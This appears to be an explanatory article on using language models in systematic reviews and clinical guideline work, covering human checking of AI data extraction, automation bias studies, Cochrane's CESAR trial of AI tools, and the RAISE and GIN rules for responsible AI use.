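The question about other studies could help detect authorship-for-sale networks, because their members keep publishing. A lack of registration is a useful warning sign but a poor test by itself. About three quarters of the retracted trials published since 2011 were unregistered, so checking registration would have flagged those but missed the rest. Many honest trials, especially older ones, are also unregistered.

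Most of these checks call for judgement, and reviewers will sometimes disagree about a trial. They can then run the meta-analysis with and without it and tell the panel whether the recommendation depends on that trial.

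## What human reviewers catch when they check a model's work

Most plans for using language models in systematic reviews rely on a person to check the output. A checker will miss some of the model's errors and may change correct values to wrong ones. Researchers have often measured how accurate the data are after the check, but have rarely measured how many errors the checker caught.

### Six reviews with and without Claude

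*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study within reviews, an experiment on methods carried out inside real reviews. In six ongoing reviews, one team extracted the data by hand. For the other team, a version of Claude made the first extraction and a person verified it. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which data then compared the two versions of 9,341 items from 63 studies. The breakdown of errors and the times below come from a talk by Gartlehner (2025), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

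| | Claude with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. The two methods hardly differed in major errors, so the main benefit of the AI-assisted method was the 41 minutes saved per study, though the time saved varied. In the review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, the chart in Gartlehner's slides appears to show that the AI-assisted method was slower, at 85 minutes compared with 60. The researchers also had trouble tracking time consistently.

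The two-point gain in accuracy is less certain than the published confidence interval of 90.4% to 91.6% suggests. That interval is about as wide as it would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but errors tend to cluster within articles. The AI-assisted method still left an average of 13 errors per study, nearly four of them major, among roughly 148 items. The verifier also missed some fabricated values.

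The real error rates are probably higher than measured for both methods. The adjudicators checked the articles only when the two versions differed (22.8% of items), so an omission that both teams made counted as correct.

These results describe Claude and a human checker together, so they do not show how accurate Claude was alone or how many of its errors the checkers corrected. An earlier pilot by the same group cannot supply those figures. Claude 2 alone got 96.3% of 160 items right, compared with 91.0% for newer versions with human help, but the pilot used ten drug trials and only 16 items per trial. Gartlehner notes that such trials are well reported and that the articles lacked only three of the requested items, so the model had few opportunities to invent an answer.

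All the Claude versions in the main study are now several generations old. The protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) describes plans for a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. The team will also give the model a mixture of its own correct and incorrect extractions to see whether it can find the errors without human help. As in the main study, the team will not check items on which both methods agree.

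### The errors that one checker leaves and adds

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 items and gets 50 wrong. A checker reviews all 1,000, corrects 70% of the errors, and wrongly alters 1% of the correct items. The checker therefore fixes 35 errors and leaves 15, but introduces about 10 new ones among the 950 items that were correct. The total falls from 50 errors to about 25, and accuracy rises from 95% to about 97.5%.

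This is a worthwhile improvement, but much smaller than "a person checked every item" suggests. The new errors may also be harder to find, because later readers will assume that a value corrected by hand is right.

A 70% catch rate may be an overestimate. Gartlehner's slides cite error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracts data alone and 16% to 24% when a second person verifies the work, which implies that the second person removes roughly 30% to 55% of the errors. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from studies with different definitions and people may check a machine's work differently from a colleague's.

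Reviewers are best at catching errors they can see by comparing the model's output with the source, such as a number copied from the wrong row. They are worse at catching omissions, because searching the whole article for a missing value uses up much of the time the model saved. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people took 36 minutes to extract a study's data, while the model took 27 seconds and its human reviewer another 13 minutes. A reviewer who takes 13 minutes is probably not reading the article closely enough to find everything the model left out.

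If a model's errors are predictable, the checker can spend more time where they occur. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, participant numbers accounted for 79 of Claude's 98 errors, often because the model had to work them out from other figures. Rechecking only the participant numbers would have covered most of the errors. A team would first need to run a test on its own topic, however, because another model or kind of trial may produce a different pattern.

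### Independent ratings and deferral

A person can also do the task without seeing the model's answer, and a third party can settle any disagreements. This takes longer, but it suits catching omissions and plausible wrong values, because the person has to search the article and has no suggested answer to accept. Sahu proposes this method for assessing risk of bias, with the model as one of two assessors.

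Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (2026), added GPT-5 to two human reviewers who were screening full articles for orthopaedic reviews. The model agreed closely with the final decisions, though there were too few included studies for precise estimates. Agreement with the final human decision is also an awkward measure for a third reviewer. The model would be most valuable when it found an eligible study that both people had rejected, but this measure would count that as a mistake unless they reconsidered.

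A team can save more work by accepting the answers on which one person and a model agree and sending the rest to a second person. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with three checklists. PRISMA covers what a systematic review should report, AMSTAR covers the quality of its methods, and PRECIS-2 rates how closely a clinical trial resembles everyday care. The researchers had human ratings of 112 reviews and 56 trials, and treated the consensus of two people as correct.

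The accuracy figures for the pairs below cover only the ratings on which person and model agreed, with the share deferred in brackets.

| Checklist | One person alone | Person and GPT-4 | Person and another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89% | 89% (25%) | 96% (35%), Claude 2 |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 91% (27%) | 95% (30%), Claude 3 Opus |
| PRECIS-2 | 75% | 80% (76%) | 86% (71%), GPT-3.5 |

These models are now outdated, and their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. Alone, they did clearly worse than people, scoring 63% to 70% on PRISMA, but most still helped identify ratings that a second person could skip. The approach saved little work on PRECIS-2, where the two human raters agreed on only 57% of the ratings. Deferral is therefore most useful for tasks that people already find fairly easy.

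Even for PRISMA, the saving may be smaller than the table suggests. Woelfle and colleagues point out that the second person may have to read most of an article to rate the deferred items, in which case rating the others would take little extra time.

Deferral also works only if the model, when wrong, is uncertain or disagrees with the first reviewer. If the model confidently gives the same wrong answer as the first reviewer, the item never reaches the second.

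### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose a second person checks the table with 50 model errors after the first, and each misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the 50, or 4.5 errors on average.

Now suppose that 10 of the 50 errors concern results in an online supplement that neither checker opens. Each checker finds 35 of the other 40, so each still has a catch rate of 70%. Both will miss the 10 in the supplement and about 0.6 of the others, so about 10.6 errors remain, more than twice as many as before.

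In general, if each error has its own probability of escaping a checker, and the two checkers find the same errors hard, then

share missed by both = m² + v,

where m is the average probability of a miss and v is the variance of that probability between errors. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only m², which is correct only if every error is equally hard to find. Here v is 0.1225, larger than the 0.09 from m².

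The second checker will also alter some correct items. The totals below assume that this person wrongly changes 1% of correct items and catches 70% of the mistakes the first checker introduced.

| Checking | Model errors left | Errors added by checkers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One person | 15 | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| Two people, unrelated misses | 4.5 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Two people, shared blind spot | 10.6 | 12.6 | 23.2 |

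If both checkers ignore the supplement, the second removes only about one more error in total. Reading the supplement would help far more than adding a third checker who also ignored it.

In data from Woelfle and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 2 were almost equally accurate on PRISMA, at 69% and 70%, but GPT-4 shared far more errors with the first human rater. If a model's errors had been unrelated to the rater's, the two would have given the same wrong answer on about 100 items at most. Claude 2 and the rater did so on 87 items, and GPT-4 and the rater did so on 239. GPT-4's agreement with the rater was almost useless as a check, because the ratings they agreed on were no more accurate than the rater's ratings overall. A team choosing a model as a second reviewer should look at which errors it shares with the human reviewers as well as how many it makes.

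Two models can also miss the same information, as when both extractors left the same cells empty in the prostate-cancer trials.

### Random audits and planted errors

When checking everything takes too long, a team can check a random sample. Sampling works well for finding frequent or systematic errors, such as a model regularly confusing standard errors with standard deviations. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate if the auditor extracts the sampled items from scratch.

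Auditing a random sample is a poor way to find rare errors. If a random 100 of 1,000 items contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If five of the 1,000 items contain errors serious enough to change a recommendation, an audit of 100 has a 59% chance of missing all five (0.9⁵).

A team is more likely to catch serious errors if it samples more heavily where errors would matter most. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, an August 2026 comment on an AI system called Quicker, recommends this instead of a full recheck. People would check the eligibility of a sample of borderline studies, the main results of the most influential trials, and risk-of-bias ratings that depend on missing data or selective reporting. They would also check that each recommendation is consistent with its evidence. The comment acknowledges that these checks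 would take away part of the speed advantage. But Quicker's numerical extraction had a precision of only about 72%, which seems too low for sampling to be enough, so someone should check every number that enters a meta-analysis.

A team can plant known errors in the table to measure how attentive the checker is, which neither full verification nor an audit shows. Suppose a coordinator adds 20 errors and the checker finds 14 of them, along with 35 of the model's own errors. The estimated catch rate is 70%, so the model probably made about 35 / 0.7 = 50 errors, of which about 15 remain.

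Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so between 5 and 41 of the model's errors could remain. The estimate is also too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The coordinator should therefore plant realistic errors, such as a death count from the wrong follow-up date rather than an impossible age, and include some omissions. Someone must then remove every planted error before the analysis, using a list that the checker cannot see.

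Researchers often plant errors in experiments on medical decisions, but no review team appears to have published such a test of AI-extracted trial data.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The most direct evidence from review work comes from a screening study, *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), in which 977 people judged whether abstracts belonged in a review. They were randomly assigned to see AI recommendations to include abstracts, AI disapprovals, or no AI opinion. The AI opinions strongly and consistently biased decisions in all three groups tested (Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals). Journal prestige had much less influence.

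The experiment supports hiding the model's verdict until the person has recorded a decision. But its participants may not have been trained reviewers, who might rely on the AI less.

There is little direct evidence on what human reviewers catch when they check a model's data extraction. In a commentary on AI in meta-analysis, Macnamara (2026) lists AI-induced bias and complacency among the questions researchers still need to study.

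The closest experiment comes from outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports, and either accepted each value or flagged it as incorrect. A similar experiment with trial reports and experienced reviewers would answer many open questions about human checking.

Studies suggest that neither training nor experience fully protects doctors from being misled by incorrect AI advice. In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than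 those who received correct advice.

An older experiment with mammograms found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that 27 radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. These results may not apply to extraction, because a checker can usually find the correct number in the article, while a radiologist has to interpret an image.

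A 2026 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* tested whether doctors can recognize false findings from the text alone. Twenty emergency doctors and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each rated four abstracts written by GPT-5, two with accurate claims and two with false claims backed by plausible explanations (Yesil, 2026, *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*). The doctors would have acted on the true abstracts in 31 of 40 ratings and on the false ones in 23 of 40. They gave both kinds almost the same scores for structure and grammar.

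This was a small survey about hypothetical decisions, and the difference between 31 and 23 could be due to chance. All the abstracts came from GPT-5, so the study cannot show that doctors trust AI-written text more than other text. It suggests that an expert who reads a summary without opening its sources provides little protection against errors, so someone has to check a guideline panel's summaries against the trials before the panel uses them.

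### When the model is better than its checker

Human checking can make a good table worse. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors that the checker corrects, and a the share of correct items that the checker wrongly alters, checking reduces the total number of errors only when

e > a / (a + c).

If a reviewer catches 70% of a model's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct items, checking reduces the total number of errors only when the model's error rate is above about 1.4%. If a model makes 5 errors in 1,000 items, the same reviewer would fix three or four of them and add about 10, leaving more than twice as many errors as before.

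Some results support letting models work alone. In a small test set, the best model tested by Sanghera and colleagues missed no eligible studies, while even the best human researcher missed some. A reviewer who could overrule that model's inclusions could easily have lost some of those studies. There is also evidence that doctors do not always benefit from a model's help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In another trial, with 92 doctors and questions about treatment, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points. The benefit of combining people and models varied between these trials, but neither showed that people made the models' answers worse.

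The argument does not yet justify removing the human check from data extraction, because most of the extraction systems in the earlier sections had error rates of 5% or more, well above the 1.4% threshold. Newer models may already be below the threshold for simple items such as the country of a trial, and a full human check of those items is hard to defend on accuracy alone.

The threshold also gives every error equal weight, although ten rounding mistakes may do no harm and one pair of swapped treatment groups in the largest trial can reverse a conclusion. Suppose only 60 of the 1,000 items feed into the outcomes that the panel considers critical. A reviewer who checks only those 60 will wrongly alter fewer than one on average, and will have checked every extracted number likely to affect the recommendation.

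The team can further reduce the errors the checker adds by making it harder to change the model's work than to approve it. In the original example, the checker made about 45 changes, 10 of them wrong. If every change needs a page reference and a second person's confirmation, that person has only about 45 items to examine and can reverse most of the wrong ones.

A person also has to be accountable for the result if a patient comes to harm, because a model cannot be. Cochrane and other organizations have formal rules on this responsibility. But a named person who approves a table without opening the articles does not make the review more accurate. For the few numbers on which a recommendation depends, that person should find each value in the trial report before seeing the model's answer.

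## CESAR: Cochrane's trial of AI tools inside real review updates

To decide how much checking a tool needs, a review team must know how often the tool fails in work like its own. Most published tests are a poor guide because they are small and reuse finished reviews, and the tool's developers often ran them, as with otto-SR. Cochrane set up CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods) to test tools independently, in reviews that its author teams are updating. In September, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later in the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have published any, even interim ones, so only the design can be judged for now.

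### How good the existing tests are

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) searched for studies up to January 2025 and found 19 that compared generative AI with people on a review task. Most of these studies tested versions of ChatGPT or Claude 2, so their error rates are for models that are long out of date.

| Task | Type of error | Range | Median |
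|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Eligible studies missed | 68–96% | 91% |
| Screening | Eligible records excluded | 0–29% | 10% |
| Screening | Ineligible records kept | 1–83% | 28% |
| Data extraction | Items wrong or missing | 4–31% | 14% |
| Risk of bias | Domains rated wrongly | 10–56% | 27% |

The paper's abstract swaps the two screening ranges, which makes the models look much more dangerous than they were. The 83% figure comes from a GPT-3.5 prompt designed to miss as few eligible records as possible. It kept 98% of them, but only by letting through nearly all the ineligible records too.

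Most of the 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. Many used a single review or a convenience sample, and the researchers often knew the right answers beforehand or adjusted their prompts during the test. In the only study that measured time, AI tools took 5 to 57 minutes to search, compared with 644 minutes for people, but missed at least 82% of the relevant studies.

Nearly all the comparisons also treated the human answers as correct by definition, giving people an error rate of 0%. The one exception was a screening test that included non-expert reviewers, who wrongly excluded 38% of the eligible records while ChatGPT excluded 5%. (ChatGPT also kept 35% of the ineligible records, and the non-experts only 2%.)

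The literature has grown a great deal since then, but its safeguards are still weak. In their June 2026 study, Lai and colleagues examined 229 studies containing 440 tests of language models on review tasks. Authors claimed that the model outperformed a comparator in 64.8% of the tests, and that it was ready for practical use in 47.5%, nearly always with qualifications. In all but one of the tests, they did not report locking the test set before adjusting their prompts.

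A team that tries many prompts on the same records will probably find one that does well by luck. Suppose a test set contains 20 eligible studies and each of ten prompts would find 90% of eligible studies in the long run. Each prompt has a 12% chance of finding all 20. If the prompts' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten got a perfect score would be 73%. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the true chance would be lower, but the best score would still be higher than that prompt's long-run rate.

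Some teams may have locked their test sets without reporting it, and Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk. But the studies scored 0.12 out of 1 for reporting protocol information, so readers usually can't tell whether a test set was locked.

Better evidence would help even teams that already have the tools. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines had used an automation tool. Many had later stopped using one, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

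### One protocol for several tools

During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers used adaptive platform trials to test several treatments at once against a single control group, dropping those that failed and adding new ones. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, apply the same design to review software. Slides from April 2026 by the principal investigator, Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, fill in some of the details. The plan is as follows:

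1. Cochrane recruits teams that are updating a review. The slides give 10 to 15 updates over six to eight months, and other descriptions give about 15.
2. For the human-only comparison, two trained people complete each task independently. All the tools share this comparison.
3. The researchers allocate the AI tools by block randomization, which keeps the number of allocations per tool roughly equal. They test both semi-automated work, in which people take part, and fully automated work.
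4. At an interim analysis, they compare each tool's results with boundaries set beforehand and drop any tool that falls short.
5. They can add another tool under the same master protocol without restarting the study.

Sharing the comparison saves a lot of work, because human screening and extraction take the most effort. The study covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. It does not test searching, risk-of-bias ratings or GRADE ratings, although the protocol allows the team to add more stages later.

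The updates are still in progress, so nobody can adjust a prompt to fit a known answer, and a model cannot have memorized the updated review from its training data. This removes two of the main weaknesses of the older tests. A model may still have seen the previous version of the review, but that version doesn't contain decisions on the new records.

The researchers will measure accuracy, time and usability. They will time each task from the start until the output has been verified, so the total will include any time people spend correcting the tool's work. To test stability, they will run each fully automated task ten times within a day and check whether every run finds the same studies.

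The researchers will class errors as major, moderate or inconsequential, and examine how they affect the review's meta-analyses and certainty ratings. According to Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, no earlier study has tried to quantify these effects.

### How Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge

Developers submitted 48 proposals. Cochrane staff first removed tools that did not cover screening or extraction, were not yet available, had never been evaluated or would cost too much to use widely. They scored the remaining 18, giving double weight to validation and to the RAISE criteria for responsible AI use. The nine highest-scoring tools went to seven volunteers from the AI Methods Group, which Cochrane runs jointly with three other organizations. Two tools were dropped because they lacked published evaluations, and the volunteers ranked the other seven.

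The top two were Laser AI, made by Evidence Prime, and Nested Knowledge. The other five are in reserve. Nested Knowledge had the highest RAISE score of the nine, 8 out of 10. Laser AI scored 6, below otto-SR, Elicit and two others, which each scored 7. But the volunteers also considered evaluation evidence, performance claims, range of functions, human oversight and dependence on user-written prompts, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane launches adaptive platform study to evaluate AI tools for evidence synthesis*. Cochrane doubted that its authors would get the advertised performance from a tool if they had to write the prompts themselves.

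Cochrane had hoped to favour open-source tools, but only one reached the final seven, and it could not extract data. Cochrane also relied on information from the developers when choosing, which is reasonable for a shortlist but is weak evidence of how the tools will perform. It states that selection is not an endorsement.

The study is independent of the two developers, though Gartlehner is affiliated with RTI International, which made an equity investment in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He discloses this and declares no personal relationship with either tool. Fixed stopping rules and blinded scoring would limit any influence from this tie.

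The fully automated test goes further than at least one developer recommends. Nowak (2026), chief technology officer of Laser AI's developer, Evidence Prime, writes in *Automation of Literature Reviews* that the tool is "not positioned as a fully automated reviewer". He expects reviewers to make the final decisions on eligibility and conclusions. If Laser AI does badly without people, it may still be useful as its developer intends.

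### What counts as the correct answer

The accuracy scores will depend heavily on who decides what is correct. Suppose an update has 50 eligible studies. The human pair finds 47 and the tool finds 48, with 46 in common, so neither finds the one remaining study.

| Reference standard | Human sensitivity | Tool sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The human pair's list (47 studies) | 100% | 98% |
| Every eligible study that either found (49) | 96% | 98% |
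| All eligible studies (50) | 94% | 96% |

If the human list is the standard, the two extra studies the tool found count as mistakes, and the tool looks slightly worse than people although it is slightly better. Blinded adjudication of the disagreements, as in Gartlehner's earlier study of Claude, would largely avoid this, but it would not catch the study that both missed. CESAR seems to have a similar arrangement, since Bertolucci, a reader who commented on the study in April 2026, mentions an "Adjudication and Data Monitoring Committee".

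### What would remove a tool

Bertolucci asked whether tools would be removed under fixed rules or at the committee's discretion. Fixed rules are harder to bend once results are known. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* gives numerical boundaries that the team set in advance. Under the accuracy rule, the team stops using a tool that crosses either boundary. Some of Flemyng's figures differ from those in Gartlehner's April slides. The slide figures are probably older and appear in brackets.

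| Measure | Stop if the estimate is | Stop if the limit of its 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity, full texts only | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 92% (90%) | below 97% (98%) |
| Major extraction errors | above 3% | above 2% (2.5%) |

A tool can also be dropped for a poor score on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. The two boundaries for this score are 57 and 75.

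The first boundary removes clearly inadequate tools, and the second removes those unlikely to reach the desired level even on the most favourable reading of the data. Neither source explains why the figures differ. If the team revised them before seeing any results, they still count as fixed in advance.

Lowering the limit for major errors from 2.5% to 2% could change whether a method is stopped. In the earlier study of Claude, major errors made up 2.7% of the items that people extracted alone and 2.5% of those extracted with Claude's help. If the 9,341 items are treated as independent, the confidence intervals are about 2.4% to 3.0% and 2.2% to 2.8%. Both intervals lie above 2%, so the newer limit would stop both methods, including ordinary human extraction. The older limit would stop neither, because 2.5% falls within both intervals.

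Both versions of the table also refer to the upper limit of the interval for every measure, although that limit is the best case for sensitivity and the worst case for errors. Taken literally, Flemyng's rule would remove a tool that made 5 major errors in 500 items, because the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. The team presumably means the lower limit for errors.

For screening, the rule is lenient when there are few studies. A tool that found 36 of 40 eligible studies would stay in the trial despite missing one in ten, because the interval would run from about 76% to 97%. A tool that found the same proportion of a larger set, 360 of 400, would be dropped, because the interval would be about 87% to 93%. Passing an interim analysis therefore doesn't show that a tool is good enough.

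The boundaries are based partly on a survey with 92 respondents. The lower boundaries come from the 25th percentile of respondents' expectations and the higher ones from the 75th, while the limits for major errors come from the Claude study. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, reports that some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant in the questions. Respondents supported using AI as long as its errors did not affect a review's findings, but a sensitivity threshold cannot test whether they do. CESAR's data on the effects of errors could eventually provide a better basis for the boundaries.

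The second boundary is called a non-inferiority margin. In drug trials, that term usually means how much worse than the control group a treatment may be. Here it is a fixed number, so a tool could do better than the human pair on a difficult review and still be dropped.

### What 10 to 15 updates can show

The trial should clearly show common problems, such as a tool that often misses studies or whose output takes longer to check than doing the work by hand, but it may miss rare, serious ones. If AI errors changed the conclusions of none of 15 updates, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. Splitting the updates between two tools would leave even more uncertainty about each. The planned analysis is exploratory and descriptive, which suits a sample of this size.

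The reviews are also a convenience sample, and updates may be easier for a tool than new reviews. Nowak writes that automation works only when the task is well specified, and in an update, an earlier team has already applied the inclusion criteria and resolved many of the ambiguous cases.

Adding tools during the study could also bias the results. If a tool is added after half of the updates are finished, the shared comparison will include human work on reviews the tool never handled. If the later reviews are easier, the new tool could look better than its predecessor for that reason alone. Comparing each tool only with human work on the same reviews would avoid this but leave less data.

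The results may not apply to later versions of the tools either. The platform can replace a tool, and the company behind a tool can change its underlying model. Ten runs in one day cannot detect such a change. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, advise reviewers to ask whether a tool's performance can change over time and whether the model version and prompts are on record. CESAR will need to report the same information for its results to be useful to a team that buys one of these tools in 2027.

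Guideline groups differ from Cochrane teams in ways that could make the results better or worse. Cochrane teams in CESAR receive training on the tools and work with experienced methodologists. A small guideline group may have neither, and would probably catch fewer of a tool's errors. But if only one person normally screens each record, the group starts from a lower baseline than a Cochrane pair and could gain more from the same tool. Gartlehner encourages other teams to adapt the protocol. A guideline group could start by having two people screen one update in the usual way, running the tool on the same records, and having someone who doesn't know the source of each decision settle disagreements.

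## Rules from Cochrane and the Guidelines International Network

Until CESAR reports, review teams must decide for themselves which tools to trust. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (a health research organization based in Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence all publish evidence reviews, and they have agreed on what they expect of authors who use AI. All four organizations' journals published the joint position in October and November 2025; one version is Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*. The Guidelines International Network (GIN), which connects more than 100 guideline developers, has separate principles and a checklist for panels. None of these documents sets a maximum error rate, and none names the person who must approve a tool or can stop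 a faulty guideline.

### What authors must justify and report

Under the joint position, authors are accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and they should make this case in the protocol, before the work begins.

Authors can support that case with published tests of the tool on similar topics, an earlier review that justified using it, or a pilot on their own records. They should also consider who will use the review, how much error those readers can tolerate and how to reduce the risk. A tool that is good enough for a quick overview of a research field may therefore be unacceptable for a guideline on drug doses. Flemyng and colleagues also give rapid reviews as an example of where AI could improve on normal practice. One person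 usually screens the abstracts, and a model working as a second reviewer could find some of the studies that person misses.

Authors must declare AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, what its results are or how certain the evidence is. The rule also covers plain language summaries and text about the overall strength of the evidence, but generally not help with spelling, grammar or structure. The report should include

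- the tool's name and version, and the date of use;
- its purpose, the steps it affected and any changes the team made to it;
- evidence that it is sound and suits this review, with any steps taken to verify its output;
- the authors' financial and other interests in the tool, and who funds it;
- its limitations and their possible effect on the review.

Authors should also share prompts, outputs, data and code "wherever possible and practical". This is the weakest part of the reporting rules, because authors decide what is practical. Without the prompt, another team cannot repeat the screening or tell whether an instruction caused an omission.

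### RAISE and the meaning of human oversight

The joint position draws on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors from several organizations. Thomas and Hair outline its history in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. After a survey with 164 responses, the team posted a single paper in September 2024, then replaced it with three papers in summer 2025. The first has recommendations for each role, the second covers building and testing tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. The team has since updated the set twice and submitted it to the journal *Research Synthesis Methods*.

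The latest version appears to be from April 2026, when Thomas and Hair presented the "updated RAISE guidance" to a US committee that is revising standards for systematic reviews (National Academies, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, 2026). The joint position refers to version 2.1, which was still in development, but tells authors to use the newest version, so their obligations can change without a new joint statement.

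Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarizes the April version by stage. The company sells one of the two tools in CESAR and stresses that the summary is only its own interpretation.

| Stage | Position on AI |
|---|---|
| Searching | Use for scoping, or to supplement a conventional search |
| Screening | Validate within the review |
| Data extraction | Validate within the review; people should look for invented and missing data |
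| Risk of bias and certainty | Supplement human assessment, and validate within the review |
| Combining results across studies | Not acceptable for LLMs; acceptable for rule-based statistical software |
| Drafting text | Do not use to interpret or summarize results across studies |

The ban on using an LLM to combine results fits the findings of MedEvidence, in which even the best model often failed to reach the reviewers' conclusion. An LLM may still write the code for a meta-analysis if the reviewer knows enough to check it.

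RAISE distinguishes verification from validation. In verification, people check the AI's output, usually all of it. In validation, the team tests the tool within its own review. If the tool does well enough, for instance as well as people, the team can use its output without checking everything. Thomas and Hair put screening, data extraction and quality assessment under validation, and drafting text and formulating questions under verification.

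Flemyng explains that a team satisfies the fourth expectation in the joint position, human oversight, by meeting the other three, which concern responsibility, justification and reporting. A person therefore does not have to see every decision. A training example by Flemyng and Lenkewitz describes a living review for national policy in which the AI could decide on titles and abstracts by itself if it performed acceptably, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit.

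This could be reasonable after a large test, but a single update of a living review is usually too small for that. If a tool finds all 5 eligible studies in an update, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. If it finds all 20 of 20, the limit falls to 14%, and if it finds all 100 of 100, to 3%. To get a useful estimate, a team would have to pool records from earlier rounds and finalize its prompt before the test.

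### Duties of developers and publishers

Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to publish how their tools work, the terms of use, full reports of their tests (including where the data came from), and the tools' strengths, limitations and possible biases. Developers are responsible for testing their own tools, but authors should also look for independent evaluations.

Review teams can use RAISE's "responsible handover framework" to assess a tool's purpose, training and test data, performance, licence and documentation, and the skills needed to use it. The team then decides whether to proceed, proceed with extra safeguards, or not proceed. The current recommendation for all tools that use LLMs is to proceed with extra safeguards, meaning verification or validation within the review.

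Flemyng's reasons for rejecting a tool include performance claims that come only from its developer, output that nobody can audit, and terms that let the company train models on uploaded material without an opt-out. Such terms could matter a great deal to a guideline panel, which may handle unpublished trial data and draft recommendations. The lack of independent performance evidence would currently count against otto-SR, however good its scores are. Asking developers for missing information can help, because some made theirs public after Cochrane contacted them.

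Organizations that produce reviews should put standards for AI into their policies, support their authors and monitor how those authors use AI. The four organizations have also promised to improve their authors' and editors' understanding of AI. But Thomas and Hair's recommendations for organizations do not include having an editor rerun a sample of the model's work, so a journal could comply by checking that the disclosure is complete without anyone checking that it is true.

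### What GIN adds for guideline panels

The joint position covers reviews, but a guideline panel also chooses the questions, decides which outcomes matter and makes the recommendations. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines International Network*, set out eight principles for using AI in this work: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Additionality means that AI should bring some gain over working without it, for example by doing a task that people lack the resources for, contributing ideas they had not considered, or making the work more efficient.

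The principles don't include instructions for particular tools. An introduction to them, reposted in *Attenzione all'intelligenza artificiale in medicina* (2025), says that using AI need not be an "all-or-nothing" decision. For example, a panel could use a model to suggest questions but not to rate the certainty of the evidence.

*GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, May 2026) added more detailed guidance on AI to the standard checklist for guideline developers. The paper reports 49 new or modified items, but its table lists 51.

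Before starting, a panel should choose its tools, budget for them, train its members and plan how to keep the tools current. It should also decide how to use AI output and how to settle disagreements about it. The checklist recommends including experts in AI and data science, which small guideline groups may struggle to afford.

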